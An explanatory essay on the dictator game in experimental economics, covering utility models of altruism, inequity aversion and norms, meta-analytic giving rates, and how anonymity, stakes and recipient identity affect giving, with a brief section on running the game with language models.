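# Dictator-game giving as a measure of non-reciprocal concern in people and AI systems

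## The dictator game and the question it is asked to answer

The dictator game is an experiment in which one player, the dictator, alone decides how to divide a sum of money with a second player, the recipient. The recipient can neither refuse the division nor respond to it later. Normally the two play once and never learn each other's identity. Economists and psychologists have run the game since the 1980s, mostly with students, and researchers have more recently run it with AI systems. The game appeals to researchers because a person who gives money to a stranger under these conditions gets nothing back, so the gift looks like concern for the stranger. Economists have disputed that inference for almost as long as they have run the game.

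In a typical version, the experimenter gives the dictator $10 and the recipient nothing, and the dictator may pass on any whole number of dollars. The list of permitted transfers is called the action set. Bolton, Katok and Zwick (1998), in *Dictator game giving*, point out that "game" is something of a misnomer, since only one person makes a decision. A dictator who simply prefers more money to less keeps all $10, as standard economic theory predicts. The giving rate is the share of the divisible money that goes to the recipient, which is different from the share of dictators who give anything. If half the dictators pass $4 and the other half pass nothing, the giving rate is 20% and the share of givers is 50%.

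### Taking away the veto

The dictator game is a simplified version of the ultimatum game, which Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze introduced in 1982. In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split a sum and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive offer, and a proposer who knows this should offer next to nothing. But Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, reviewed later experiments and found that the vast majority of offers were between 40% and 50% of the sum, with almost none below 20%. Responders often rejected low offers.

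A generous ultimatum offer is hard to interpret because the proposer may be acting out of self-interest. In *Fairness and the Assumptions of Economics*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986) asked Canadian students to mark which offers they would accept in an ultimatum game over $10. In each of three groups, between 51% and 59% demanded more than $1.50. A proposer who offered $1.50 would therefore keep $8.50 at most 49% of the time, for an expected payoff of at most $4.17. An even split would yield $5 if everyone accepted it. A selfish proposer who anticipated these responses might well prefer the even split.

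Kahneman and his co-authors therefore ran a second experiment in which the recipient could not reject the division. They told 161 psychology students at Cornell to divide $20 with an anonymous classmate, either keeping $18 and giving $2 or keeping $10 and giving $10. Of these students, 122 (76%) chose the even split. The researchers considered this stronger evidence of fairness to strangers than any ultimatum offer, since fear of rejection could not explain it.

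The 76% needs careful interpretation because the stakes were small and the options were limited. List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, describes the choice as hypothetical, but the original paper records that the experimenters drew eight pairs at random and paid them. Bolton and colleagues put a student's chance of payment at about 0.05, so the $8 a student gave up by splitting evenly had an expected cost of roughly 40 cents. Students could choose only an even split or a very lopsided one, so a student who would have liked to pass $5 could not. Engelmann and Strobel (2007), in *Preferences over Income Distributions*, suggest that the lack of a middle option explains why the figure so far exceeds later ones.

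A follow-up in the same class gives some idea of why students split evenly. Students could now take $5 and give $5 to someone who had split evenly, or take $6 and give $6 to someone who had kept $18. Of those who had themselves split evenly, 88% gave up the extra dollar to share with the even splitter, leaving the person who had kept $18 with nothing. Of those who had kept $18, 31% did the same. This pattern fits a rule about how people ought to behave at least as well as it fits a general wish for strangers to have more money.

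The version that became standard comes from *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments* (Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues, 1994). The study tested whether fairness alone could explain ultimatum offers by comparing games played for the same sums, with and without the responder's veto, and with and without real payment. Dictators sat in one room and recipients in another. Everyone received a fee for turning up, and in the paid sessions they also received their payoffs from the game. If proposers offered money purely out of fairness, removing the veto should not have changed their offers. With real money at stake, the outcomes of the two games differed significantly, so proposers in the ultimatum game must offer some of the money to avoid rejection. Doubling the sum from $5 to $10 did not alter this conclusion.

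Bolton and colleagues report that 79% of dictators with $10 still gave something, 20% gave half, and the most common gift was $3. Across later experiments, dictators gave about a fifth of their money on average. The dictator game removes the veto that recipients have in the ultimatum game, and with it one selfish reason for giving. What dictators give could reflect more than regard for the other person, however, because the experimenter and the instructions remain, and dictators' beliefs about both may affect their choice.

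### What a gift of $3 could mean

Non-reciprocal concern means caring about someone else's welfare for their sake, without expecting repayment, a better reputation or approval. It is a motive, but the dictator game measures only how much money one player gives another.

A dictator who gives away $3 of her $10 may care about the recipient. Or she may think that a windfall belongs partly to both of them, a view about fair shares that she could hold even if she disliked the recipient. Or she may enjoy giving. Economists call this satisfaction warm glow. It does not depend on the good that the gift does, so she would feel it even if the recipient were going to get the same $3 from somebody else.

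Our dictator may also pass $3 because people in her position are supposed to pass something, without thinking much about the recipient. She would then be following a social norm, which *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (Krupka and Weber, 2013) defines as a shared perception of how appropriate an action is. A norm applies to the action itself, so two actions with the same result can fall under different norms.

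The wish for approval is harder to exclude than it looks, because the experimenter is also an audience. Bolton and colleagues describe a dictator who worries about looking greedy to the people running the session. She may dislike the stigma, or she may expect that greedy participants won't be invited to the next paid experiment, in which case her generosity is ordinary self-interest. List adds that the situation itself suggests she should share, since an authority figure has just handed her money and is now asking whether she would like to give some away. This kind of pressure to do what the experimenter seems to expect is called experimenter demand.

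Finally, she may be wrong about the rules. People often return kindnesses in ordinary life, so she may give out of habit even when the recipient cannot repay her. She may also doubt that the promised anonymity is real.

A person can give for several of these reasons at once, and the basic game cannot distinguish them. Engelmann and Strobel make a similar criticism of two-player dictator games in general. When a dictator gives money to a recipient who has less, the transfer both reduces inequality and helps the worse-off player, so a dislike of inequality and a concern for the worse-off player lead to the same choice.

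### Three ways to write the motive down

Economists turn motives into utility functions, formulas that score each possible division on the assumption that the dictator picks the one with the highest score. The simplest formula for altruism puts a weight *a*, between 0 and 1, on the other person's money:

U = (1 − a) ln(own) + a ln(other)

Because of the logarithm, each extra dollar a player receives adds less to the score than the one before. At the best division, a small extra amount would raise the score equally whichever player received it, so (1 − a)/own = a/other, and the recipient gets the fraction *a* of the total. With $10 and a = 0.2, the dictator passes $2, which scores about 1.80, compared with 1.76 for passing $1 and 1.78 for passing $3.

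This is convenient because the giving rate can be read as the weight on the other person, but it also causes a good deal of confusion. If the recipient starts with nothing, "other" and "gift" are the same number, so a dictator who cares about the recipient's money and one who cares only about the size of her own gift have identical formulas and make identical choices. No amount of data from the basic game can separate altruism from warm glow. Separating them requires that the recipient also have money from another source.

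Inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal payoffs whether one is behind or ahead, has a different shape. For two players Fehr and Schmidt write it as

U = own − α × (amount by which the other is ahead) − β × (amount by which one is ahead oneself)

where at most one of the two gaps is above zero. They assume that β is at least 0 and below 1, and that being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead, so α is no smaller than β. Suppose the dictator has $10 and passes *g*, up to half. She keeps 10 − g and leads by 10 − 2g, which gives

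U = (10 − g) − β(10 − 2g) = 10(1 − β) + (2β − 1)g

Each dollar the dictator passes costs her one dollar and narrows the gap by two, so it changes her score by 2β − 1 and raises it only if β exceeds one half. With β = 0.6, her score rises from 4 when she keeps everything to 4.6 when she passes $3 and 5 at the even split. With β = 0.4, it falls from 6 to 5.4 to 5. Passing more than half lowers her score because she loses money and ends up with less than the recipient. Under this formula, a dictator therefore gives either half or nothing, except at exactly β = 0.5, where she is indifferent among all gifts up to half.

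About 60% of the dictators in the Forsythe experiment gave more than nothing but less than half. Fehr and Schmidt concede that the data clearly refute their prediction here, and they propose letting the discomfort of being ahead grow faster than the gap. One version replaces β times the gap with the gap squared, divided by 16. A dictator with $10 then scores 3.75 for keeping everything, 6 for giving $3 and 5 for an even split, so $3 is her best choice. This change accounts for the intermediate gifts, but the shape of the curve can be chosen freely, so the model can fit almost any gift up to half.

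Inequity aversion should not count as a kind of concern either. The same formula implies that a person who has less than the other will pay to make the other poorer. Fehr and Schmidt calculate that, with α = 4, she would give up a dollar to cost the other person $1.25. Someone who cares about the recipient for the recipient's sake has no such reason to destroy the recipient's money.

The remaining formula is money minus a cost of breaking a norm. Krupka and Weber score an action by its money value plus a weight γ times its social appropriateness, on a scale from −1 to 1. It comes to the same thing, and is easier to read, to start from the most appropriate action and charge the dictator for falling short of it:

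U = own − γ × (rating of the most appropriate action − rating of the chosen action)

Krupka and Weber got the ratings by describing dictator games to 199 people who never played them. These raters earned a bonus if their answer to a randomly drawn item matched the most common answer in their session, which gave them a reason to report the shared view rather than their own. For a standard $10 game, the average rating was 0.87 for the even split, −0.16 for passing $3 and −0.80 for keeping everything. Keeping everything is therefore rated 1.67 points below the even split. For a dictator with γ = 2, that gap takes 3.34 off the score for keeping the $10, leaving 6.66 against 5 for the even split, so she keeps the money. With γ = 4, it takes off 6.68, leaving 3.32, so she splits evenly.

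If money counts dollar for dollar, no value of γ makes $3 the best choice with these average ratings. The linear version of inequity aversion has the same problem. Krupka and Weber avoid it by treating choice as partly random, so that higher-scoring actions are more likely but not certain. Fitted to several experiments, their model implies that people will give up about $5 to take a socially appropriate action instead of an inappropriate one.

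### Changing the observers, the hints or the options

The formulas for altruism and inequity aversion depend only on final sums of money, not on who is watching or how the instructions are worded. A dictator who follows either formula should therefore give the same amount in public and in private, and ignore hints about what is expected of her. Her beliefs about the payoffs still matter, however, and secrecy can change them. Engelmann and Strobel note that elaborate anonymity may make dictators suspect that the recipient does not exist. A fall in giving under anonymity is therefore evidence against concern for the recipient only if the dictators still believed the recipient existed.

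Changing the dictator's options is a cleaner test. Suppose the dictator has $10, the recipient already has $5, and the dictator may pass up to $5. With a = 0.4, she wants the recipient to end up with 40% of the $15, which is $6, so she passes $1. If she could also take some of the recipient's money, she would still pass $1, because that is still the best division available. A dictator with a = 0.2 wants the recipient to have $3, so she gives nothing in the first case and would take $2 in the second. Under both the altruism formula and inequity aversion, some people who gave nothing may start taking, but no one who gave has a reason to stop. List found that far fewer dictators gave once they could also take, which is the main reason to doubt that standard gifts reveal a fixed preference over outcomes.

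A norm can change with all of this because people rate actions rather than final divisions. Krupka and Weber's raters also judged a version in which both players start with $5 and the dictator may give or take up to $5. The possible final divisions are the same as in the standard game, but taking the other player's $5 to end with $10 received an average rating of −0.90, lower than the −0.80 for keeping $10 in the standard game. Leaving the even split alone averaged 0.93. For a dictator with γ = 2.8, having everything scores 5.32 in the standard game, more than the 5 for sharing equally. In the version with taking, it scores only 4.88, so she doesn't take the recipient's money. A hint in the instructions could also affect giving by changing what seems appropriate.

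It is less clear how anonymity should affect giving if dictators are following norms. Krupka and Weber attribute the force of norms both to other people's readiness to punish or reward and to the feelings that come with keeping or breaking a rule. Privacy weakens the outside pressure but may not affect the feelings. By contrast, a dictator who gives only to win others' approval should stop giving once she is convinced that nobody can connect her with her decision. The norm formula can explain any result if a researcher can choose the ratings after seeing the gifts. Collecting the ratings beforehand, from people who do not play, makes the formula testable.

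### Language models as dictators

A language model is a program that takes in text and writes by repeatedly computing what is likely to come next. The text a user supplies is the prompt. A system prompt is a standing instruction, usually from a product's developer, that the model receives before the user's text, such as an instruction to act as a careful shopping assistant. Both affect only the conversation in which they appear, while fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples or on ratings of the model's answers, changes the model itself. A language-model agent is a language model that chooses actions, either in a described situation or through real tools such as a payment service. Researchers began giving these models the dictator game partly because it is easy to run. The rules fit in a paragraph, the answer is a number, and decades of human results are available for comparison.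 Some hoped that models could stand in for human participants in trial runs of experiments. Others wanted to know how a system that handles money or negotiates for one person would treat another who can do nothing for it in return. Usually, though, the dollars exist only in the prompt and nobody receives them. The closest human comparison is the unpaid condition of Forsythe and colleagues, where dictators' gifts followed a different distribution from those of dictators who played for real money.

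## Running the basic game and reading its results

A session of the dictator game takes about an hour and needs little more than a large room, some envelopes and cash. Small choices at each step affect what we can infer from the gifts, so anyone who reports a giving rate should also report how they ran the session.

Most experimenters recruit students. In *An Experimental Test of Warm Glow Giving*, Crumpler and Grossman advertised by email, in dormitories and in classes at a university in Minnesota, and accepted the first people who replied. They paid each participant $2 for turning up. When the recipients are also participants, a fee like this means they leave with some money even if the dictator keeps everything, which may reassure the dictator.

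Experimenters pair people in one of three ways. They make half the participants dictators and the other half recipients, have everyone give to one person and receive from another, or have everyone make a decision and then randomly choose whose decision counts. Only in the first arrangement do dictators have no reason to think about what they might receive. In the other two, a participant may give because she hopes others are giving too, which reintroduces some of the reciprocity that the game is supposed to exclude.

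The instructions should explain the payoffs without recommending a choice, and a short quiz can show whether participants understand them. Crumpler and Grossman asked participants how much a woman called Sarah and her chosen charity would each receive if she passed $4. They concede that such a quiz could suggest that the experimenter wants participants to give nothing. In the basic game, the experimenter gives the dictator her endowment, the money she holds before deciding. Dictators who earned the money tend to give less.

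Payment has to be private and believable. In the Minnesota sessions, each participant drew a random five-digit code, wrote her decision on a sheet marked only with that code, dropped the sheet in a box, and later picked up an envelope with the same code. A randomly chosen participant watched the procedure and helped mail the donations. Without such a check, a dictator may doubt that her gift will reach anyone.

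Many experimenters save money by collecting several decisions from each person and paying for only one. As in the Kahneman experiment, this means each gift costs the giver less on average than its stated amount. Eckel, Hoover and colleagues (2023), in *Using social norms to explain giving behavior*, put dictator games with a $20 endowment into a 15-part survey and paid each student for one part drawn at random. If each part was equally likely to be drawn, a $10 gift cost the student at most about 67 cents on average.

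### What the average hides

Suppose two groups of ten dictators each have $10 to divide. In one group, everyone passes $3. In the other, six people pass $5 and four pass nothing. The giving rate is 30% in both groups, but the share of givers is 100% in the first and 60% in the second. The first group looks like ten people who each put some weight on the recipient's money. The second looks like six people who follow a rule of equal division and four who either reject the rule or don't think it applies. If a change in the procedure then lowers both giving rates to 20%, everyone in the first group may have given a dollar less, while two people in the second may have stopped giving. An experimenter who records only the average can't distinguish these changes.

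Actual results mix these patterns. The standard summary is *Dictator Games: A Meta Study* (2011), in which Engel combined 616 experimental conditions from about 25 years of research. On average, dictators gave about 28% of the money they could share. In the more than 20,000 individual decisions that Engel could reconstruct, 36.11% of dictators gave nothing, 16.74% gave exactly half, 5.44% gave everything, and the remaining 42% or so gave some other amount.

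If we treat all endowments as equal, roughly a fifth of the money passed came from the one in eighteen dictators who gave everything, and nearly a third came from those who split evenly. Dictators who gave anything passed about 44% of their endowment on average. So the mean of 28% does not describe a typical person, and it would be a mistake to read it as the weight people place on a stranger's welfare.

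Engel's average also combines different games, including experiments with charities and needy people as recipients. *Unearned endowment and charity recipient lead to higher donations* (Umer, Kurosaki and Iwasaki, 2022) combined only laboratory experiments. Eckel and colleagues report its averages as 21% for student recipients and 45% for charities. The 21% figure is the better benchmark for the basic game. Engel's other results have held up fairly well. According to FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in a database of replications, Zhang and Ortmann (2014) re-analysed them and found them robust, apart from the way Engel coded experiments that let dictators take money.

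### Who receives the money

If dictators care about how the recipient fares, they should give more to someone who needs the money more. Eckel and Grossman tested this in 1996 with a procedure that hid decisions even from the experimenter. Their dictators gave 10.6% to another student and 31% to the American Red Cross. Crumpler and Grossman quote the 1996 paper's conclusion that "altruism requires context". An anonymous fellow student gives a dictator little reason to feel concern. A small gift in the basic game is therefore weak evidence that a dictator lacks concern for others, since the recipient may not need the money more than the dictator does.

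In the 2023 experiment, Eckel and colleagues had the same 710 Rice University students play with different recipients, so differences between groups of givers cannot explain the results. The students gave about 32% of the $20 to another student, whether a new freshman or someone from their own year. They gave 58% to UNICEF's COVID-19 relief work in India, after reading a description of overcrowded hospitals and oxygen shortages. About 26% gave everything to UNICEF, compared with 6% who gave everything to a freshman and 2% to a classmate. The recipient had much less effect on whether students gave at all, since 21% gave nothing to UNICEF and 27% to 29% gave nothing to a student.

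Concern for the recipient would produce this result, but so would a social norm. Eckel and colleagues had the students rate each transfer by Krupka and Weber's method, with a bonus for matching the most common answer. On average, the students rated an even split highest when the recipient was a student and giving everything highest when it was the charity. These were also the most common gifts in each game. The students rated each game just after playing it, so some may have adjusted their ratings to suit their own choices, although the bonus gave them a reason not to. Even with perfect ratings, the effects of need and norm would be hard to separate, because people presumably think it right to give more to those in greater need. The comparison does count against the view that dictators give a customary token amount regardless of who benefits.

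### Bigger stakes and imaginary money

A gift of $3 costs so little that it may not predict what a person would do with a month's wages. Larney, Rotella and Barclay (2019), in *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers*, combined 18 comparisons in which dictators divided larger or smaller sums of real money. Dictators gave a slightly smaller share of larger sums. The difference was 0.145 standard deviations, where the standard deviation measures how widely individual gifts vary. If gifts vary as much as they did between classmates at Rice, the difference is about 3.5 percentage points.

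However, the stakes in these experiments were rarely high. The median ratio of the larger sum to the smaller was 4.5, and the median larger sum was only $20. Giving tended to drop more when the gap between the sums was wider, though with 18 data points this trend is significant at the usual threshold only in a one-sided test. Extending the trend to a hundredfold increase gives a drop of 0.44 standard deviations, or about 11 percentage points. One experiment in Bangladesh raised the stakes a hundredfold, to about 100 days' wages, and found a far larger drop in its standard giving version, but it had only 45 participants.

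As stakes rise, the giving rate can fall while the sacrifice grows. Someone who passes 28% of $10 gives up $2.80, and someone who passes 17% of $1,000 gives up $170. A modest decline in the rate therefore does little to weaken the case that gifts show concern. It is a bigger problem for the simplest norm formula, which predicts a steep decline. Take the dictator with γ = 4, who splits $10 evenly because keeping it all would lose her 6.68 points for breaking norms. If the endowment is $20 and the ratings stay the same, keeping everything scores 13.32 and an even split scores 10, so she now gives far less than half. Experiments have not found such a steep drop over the range of stakes they have mostly tested. A defender of the formula can let γ grow with the stake, which is plausible (keeping $1,000 seems worse than keeping $10), but that is an additional assumption. The altruism formula with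 logarithms doesn't need it, because it predicts the same share at any stake.

Imaginary money lets researchers use stakes of any size at no cost, but giving it away is much weaker evidence of concern for the recipient because the dictator loses nothing. Larney and colleagues excluded hypothetical games from their analysis for this reason, and they describe the evidence on whether people give more in them as mixed. Forsythe and colleagues did find that paid and unpaid dictators behaved differently. A person dividing imaginary dollars may be honestly predicting what she would do with real ones, or she may be saying what she thinks she ought to do. Her answer cannot show that she would give up real money for the recipient.

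### Changing the price of giving

In the basic game, a dollar for the recipient always costs the dictator a dollar. Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, varied this price by giving 176 economics students tokens that were worth different amounts to the two players. When each of 40 tokens was worth three points if kept and one if passed, every point for the recipient cost the dictator three. With the values reversed, every point for the recipient cost the dictator a third of a point. Each student made 8 or 11 such decisions, at prices from a quarter of a point to four points, and the experimenters paid out one of those decisions at ten cents a point.

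Varying the price of giving distinguishes between people who behave alike in the basic game. The table shows how many tokens three ideal types would pass and how many the students passed on average.

| Tokens and their value | Cares only about own payoff | Wants equal payoffs | Wants the largest total | Students' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 tokens: 3 points kept, 1 passed | 0 | 30 | 0 | 8.0 |
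| 60 tokens: 1 point kept, 1 passed | 0 | 30 | any number | 14.6 |
| 40 tokens: 1 point kept, 3 passed | 0 | 10 | 40 | 12.8 |

Someone who wants equal payoffs passes more tokens when each is worth less to the other person, because closing the gap then takes more of them. Someone who wants the largest total gives away every token when tokens are worth more to the other person and keeps them all when they are worth less. About 23% of the students behaved exactly like the selfish type, 14% always equalised payoffs and 6% always sent the tokens to whoever gained most from them. That last group had only eleven members, and six of them kept everything when a token was worth the same to both people. In the basic game, those six would have looked selfish, although they gave away all their tokens whenever a token was worth more to the other person.

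Andreoni and Miller also tested whether each student's choices were consistent with one another. Suppose a student has 40 tokens, each worth 3 points to her if she keeps it or 1 point to the recipient if she passes it. She passes 35, leaving herself 15 points and the recipient 35. In a second decision the values are swapped, and she passes only 5, leaving herself 35 points and the recipient 15. In each decision, she could have produced the outcome she chose in the other with about 27 tokens and used the remaining 13 to add more points. No stable ranking of outcomes in which extra points are welcome can produce both choices.

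The generalised axiom of revealed preference, the GARP of the title, rules out contradictions of this kind, including those that appear only across a chain of decisions. If a person's choices satisfy it, some well-behaved utility function over the two payoffs could have produced them. Eighteen of the 176 students broke this axiom or a stricter version of it, only three by more than a trivial margin. The test was hard to pass by luck. In simulations, 78% of people choosing at random failed it with 8 decisions, and 95% with 11.

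So most students traded off their own money against the recipient's in a consistent way, as people do when they care about both. But the perfectly selfish students also passed the test, and so would someone who always divides the money equally. A student moved only by warm glow would pass too, if she measures her gift by what the recipient gets. Consistency shows that a student has stable preferences about the two payoffs, but not why she has them.

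In the last session, 34 students were given fixed, mostly unequal divisions of tokens and chose what each token would be worth to both players, from nothing to ten cents. Lowering the value made both players poorer. Eight students lowered it at least once, mostly when the other player was ahead. But students chose the full ten cents in 88% of decisions, so most of them were willing to let a stranger end up with far more than they did.

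### Differences between societies

Nearly all the dictators so far were students in rich countries. Henrich and colleagues (2010), in *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*, ran dictator and ultimatum games in 15 populations, including foragers, herders and wage earners, with stakes of similar purchasing power in each place. Communities that bought more of their food, instead of growing or hunting it, tended to make higher offers. *Social preferences across different populations*, a meta-analysis of ultimatum and dictator games, reviews field studies with the same pattern but notes that Engel's pooled results seem to fit it less well.

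The link with markets suggests that people learn part of what they do in the game from how their community deals with strangers. This is consistent with giving as a norm, but regular trade might also lead people to care more about those outside their own circle, and a correlation across communities cannot distinguish between these explanations. Anonymity is also harder to believe in a village where everyone knows everyone, so the same instructions may create a different game there. A giving rate of 20% or 28% therefore depends on who is playing and under what rules, and is unlikely to be the same for all people.

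## Hiding the giver and removing hints about what is expected

The recipient sees how much they receive, other participants may notice who gives, and the experimenter usually has a record of every decision. If a dictator gives to look good to one of these audiences, hiding her decision from that audience should make her keep more, whereas a dictator who cares about the recipient has no such reason to change her gift.

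Ordinary anonymity hides the giver's identity from the recipient, but the recipient still learns what the giver decided, and the experimenter knows who the giver was. Winking (2014), in *Anonymity versus Privacy in the Dictator Game*, points out that this is unusual. Outside the laboratory, people rarely find out that somebody chose not to help them without also finding out who. Someone who doesn't share a windfall normally keeps the whole decision secret.

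### A double-blind session

In a double-blind session, neither the recipient nor the experimenter can link a decision to a person. The best-known procedure comes from *Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games*, a 1991 working paper by Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues that became a journal article in 1994. They suspected that dictators in earlier experiments had worried about what the experimenter thought of them.

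Fifteen people gathered in room A and fourteen in room B, and each received $5 for coming. One person in room A became the monitor, who earned another $10 for handling the envelopes and checking that everyone followed the written instructions. The monitor called the others up one at a time and gave each a plain envelope from a box of fourteen. Twelve envelopes each held ten $1 bills and ten blank slips of paper, and the other two each held twenty blank slips.

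Each participant took her envelope to the back of the room and opened it inside a large cardboard box. She had to put back ten pieces of paper, in any mixture of bills and slips, and pocket the other ten, so every returned envelope was equally thick. To give $2, for example, she would return two bills and eight slips. She sealed the envelope, dropped it in a box with the rest and left. The monitor then took that box to room B, called the recipients out one by one, opened an envelope for each, noted its contents on a sheet without names and gave them to the recipient.

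The two envelopes without money hide what each participant did even if every dictator keeps all the money, because a participant who returned only blank slips might never have had any. If every envelope had contained money and all came back with only blank slips, the experimenter would know that everyone had kept it.

Over three double-blind sessions, 36 dictators had money to divide. About two-thirds gave nothing, and 84% gave either nothing or $1. Two gave half, and one gave $9. Koch and Normann (2006), in *Giving in Dictator Games*, put the average gift at 9.2% of the money, compared with 24% in the experiment by Forsythe and colleagues. Hoffman and her co-authors concluded that dictators give mainly because of what others may think, and that the few larger gifts in these sessions come close to measuring a pure preference for fairness.

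Even so, people still share about 40% of the time under this kind of secrecy, according to *Hardnose the Dictator* (Cherry, Shogren and Frykblom, 2002). In that study, almost everyone kept everything only when the money was also earned and the stakes were higher. *Smile, Dictator, You're on Camera* (2017) puts the figure for this combination at 97%.

The comparison between 24% and 9.2% has a more serious weakness, because the two experiments differed in more than secrecy. Forsythe and colleagues told participants that $10 was "provisionally allocated to each pair". Hoffman and colleagues point out that this phrase suggests both players have some claim to the money. Their double-blind instructions left it out and told dictators to pocket whatever they did not return. Their dictators also handled cash instead of filling in a form, and knew that two people in the room had no money to give. Any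 of these changes could have reduced giving.

### Taking the secrecy away in steps

In 1996, Hoffman, McCabe and Smith tried to separate the effects of some of these changes by comparing four versions of the game. EconPort's online handbook of experimental economics describes the versions on its page *Social Distance and Other-Regarding Behaviors in Dictator Games*.

| Version | How it differs from the one above | Who can link a decision to a person |
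|---|---|---|
| Double Blind 1 | The procedure just described | Nobody |
| Double Blind 2 | No paid monitor, and every envelope contains money | Nobody, unless every dictator keeps everything |
| Single Blind 1 | The experimenter opens each dictator's envelope at a desk and records the decision | The experimenter |
| Single Blind 2 | Dictators write their decision on a form, and the experimenter pays them accordingly | The experimenter, who also deals with each dictator directly |

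Gifts tended to rise from the first version to the last, as the researchers had predicted. But most of the differences between individual versions were not statistically significant, so the evidence supports a gradual change across versions rather than a sudden drop once the experimenter can't see the choices. Comparing Double Blind 2 with Single Blind 1 gives the best evidence of how the experimenter's presence as an audience affects giving, because little changes between them except what the experimenter knows.

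The researchers attributed the slope to social distance, their term for the degree to which participants feel they are in a relationship where people return favours. On this account, many gifts come from the everyday habit of returning kindnesses, and a more isolated setting makes that habit seem less relevant.

Bolton and colleagues ran a more direct test. In one session, the experimenter paid each dictator at her desk and so saw every decision. Of these 27 dictators, 56% gave nothing, which was already closer to the double-blind results than to those of Forsythe and colleagues. The researchers then ran a version with nearly the same instructions in which dictators put their gifts in identical unmarked boxes, dropped them in a common bin and left without reporting anything. Giving did not fall, and was slightly higher than when the experimenter saw each decision.

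They concluded that dictators give much more in some experiments than in others because of differences in the written instructions, not in secrecy. Their evidence about instructions is weaker than their evidence about secrecy, because they compared instructions across experiments that also differed in other ways. They also had so few dictators that they could have missed a moderate effect of secrecy.

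In *Big Experimenter Is Watching You! Anonymity and Prosocial Behavior in the Laboratory*, Barmettler, Fehr and Zehnder (2011) addressed the problem of mixed procedures by making the same change in anonymity in three of the most common games for studying social preferences. Hiding decisions from the experimenter had no significant effect in any of them.

The experimenter's presence may matter more to some people than to others. In *Power motivation arousal promotes prosocial behavior in the dictator game*, Wang, Qu and colleagues (2022) showed 140 Chinese students either a nature documentary or scenes of guards dominating prisoners, which were meant to arouse a desire for power. They gave each student 10 yuan and invited them to donate to a student from a poor family who had been in a car accident. Half handed their envelope to the experimenter, who recorded the amount, and half put it in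 a donation box. Students who had watched the documentary gave an average of 3.60 yuan with the experimenter watching and 3.14 without, a difference that could easily be chance. Those who had watched the prison scenes gave 5.71 yuan with the experimenter watching and 2.91 without.

The researchers also asked participants whether they thought their decision had been private. The answers differed sharply between the two conditions, so disbelief in the secrecy cannot explain the small effect in the documentary group. The experimenter seems to have mattered little as an audience to students in an ordinary frame of mind, but a desire for status made that audience important.

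### Hiding the game from the recipient

Even an anonymous dictator may dislike the thought of a recipient opening an empty envelope and realising that someone has kept all the money. Koch and Normann tested this by hiding the game from some recipients. They followed the double-blind procedure at a college near London, with £1 coins and metal discs in place of bills and slips, and posted the gifts to people picked at random from British telephone directories. In one version, the recipient got the instructions along with any money. In the other, the recipient got an envelope with no explanation and did not know there had been an experiment.

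When recipients knew about the game, 42% of dictators gave something and the average gift was 10.3%. When recipients did not know, 36% gave something and the average was 9.4%. Koch and Normann conclude that people who give in complete secrecy do so for internal reasons. These could include concern for the recipient, but also warm glow, guilt or a wish to think well of themselves. The two averages are close to each other and to the 9.2% in the original double-blind sessions. But each version had only 36 dictators, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 20 percentage points in the share who gave.

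Winking ran a larger version with 383 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each had $1 to divide in steps of five cents. Dictators gave 19.3 cents on average when the recipient would learn about the game and 13.5 cents when the recipient would see only an unexplained bonus. This drop of almost a third narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the true effect could plausibly be anything from nothing to about 12 cents.

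In a third version, the recipient would learn about the game only if the dictator gave nothing, so a dictator could keep the recipient from finding out by giving five cents. The share who gave nothing was 34%, compared with 49% when recipients always learned about the game, and the share who gave exactly five cents was 16% instead of 5%. Some people evidently paid a nickel to avoid exposure, much as dictators in other experiments pay to leave the game quietly. A fourth version did the reverse, letting dictators keep everything without the recipient ever knowing. In that version 57% kept everything, not significantly more than the 49% who did when recipients always learned about the game. So the recipient's knowledge seems to bother people who keep everything more than it motivates people who give.

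### Seeing the recipient

Experimenters can change the relationship between the players by hiding the dictator or by changing what the dictator knows about the recipient. Bohnet and Frey did the second in experiments reported in *Social Distance and Other-Regarding Behavior in Dictator Games*, a 1999 comment that takes its title from the 1996 paper. New economics students at the University of Zurich had 13 Swiss francs to divide, about $10 at the time. They put their gifts in envelopes marked only with a number, and neither the experimenters nor the other students could find out who had given what.

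In the basic version of this secret game, 39 dictators gave an average of 26%, and only 28% of them gave nothing. These results differ greatly from those of Hoffman and her colleagues. In their 1999 reply, *Social Distance and Other-Regarding Behavior in Dictator Games*, they note that their own dictators and recipients were in separate rooms. The Zurich students all sat in the same room, so a dictator could hardly doubt that her recipient existed. They were also classmates at the start of a degree, and Bohnet and Frey had expected factors like these to make them slightly more generous.

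When recipients held up a number so that their dictators could see who they were, the average gift rose to 35%, not a significant change. When recipients also gave their name, where they came from, what they planned to study and their hobbies, it rose to 52%, even though they still did not know who their dictator was. In another version, the two players stood and looked at each other in silence for a few seconds, and the average gift was 50%.

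The last two averages are almost the same, but the individual gifts were distributed differently. When the dictator and recipient had looked at each other, 71% of dictators gave exactly half. When only the dictator knew who the other person was, 16% did, and the other gifts varied widely. Being recognisable seems to push people towards an equal split, while knowing something about the recipient seems to make them more generous by varying amounts. The one-way result is better evidence for concern, because the recipient could not hold the dictator to account. Each group had only 18 to 25 dictators.

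At the other extreme, researchers have shown dictators pictures of eyes, which suggest that someone is watching when no one is. Winking summarized this research in 2014 and concluded that such pictures make people more likely to give something but do not increase the amounts. That would make sense if people mainly want to avoid being seen to give nothing. But Northover and colleagues combined a larger set of experiments in 2017 and found no reliable increase in either the likelihood of giving or the amounts, so these experiments are poor evidence that concern for reputation drives giving.

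### Does giving collapse?

People give little, about 10% on average, under the full double-blind procedure with an unknown recipient. Koch and Normann reproduced that figure with other students in another country, and Eckel and Grossman's dictators gave a similar share to a fellow student under similar secrecy. It is less certain that secrecy causes the low giving, as the claim that giving collapses under anonymity implies. Experiments that changed only the secrecy have mostly found small effects or none, though few had enough participants to rule out a moderate one.

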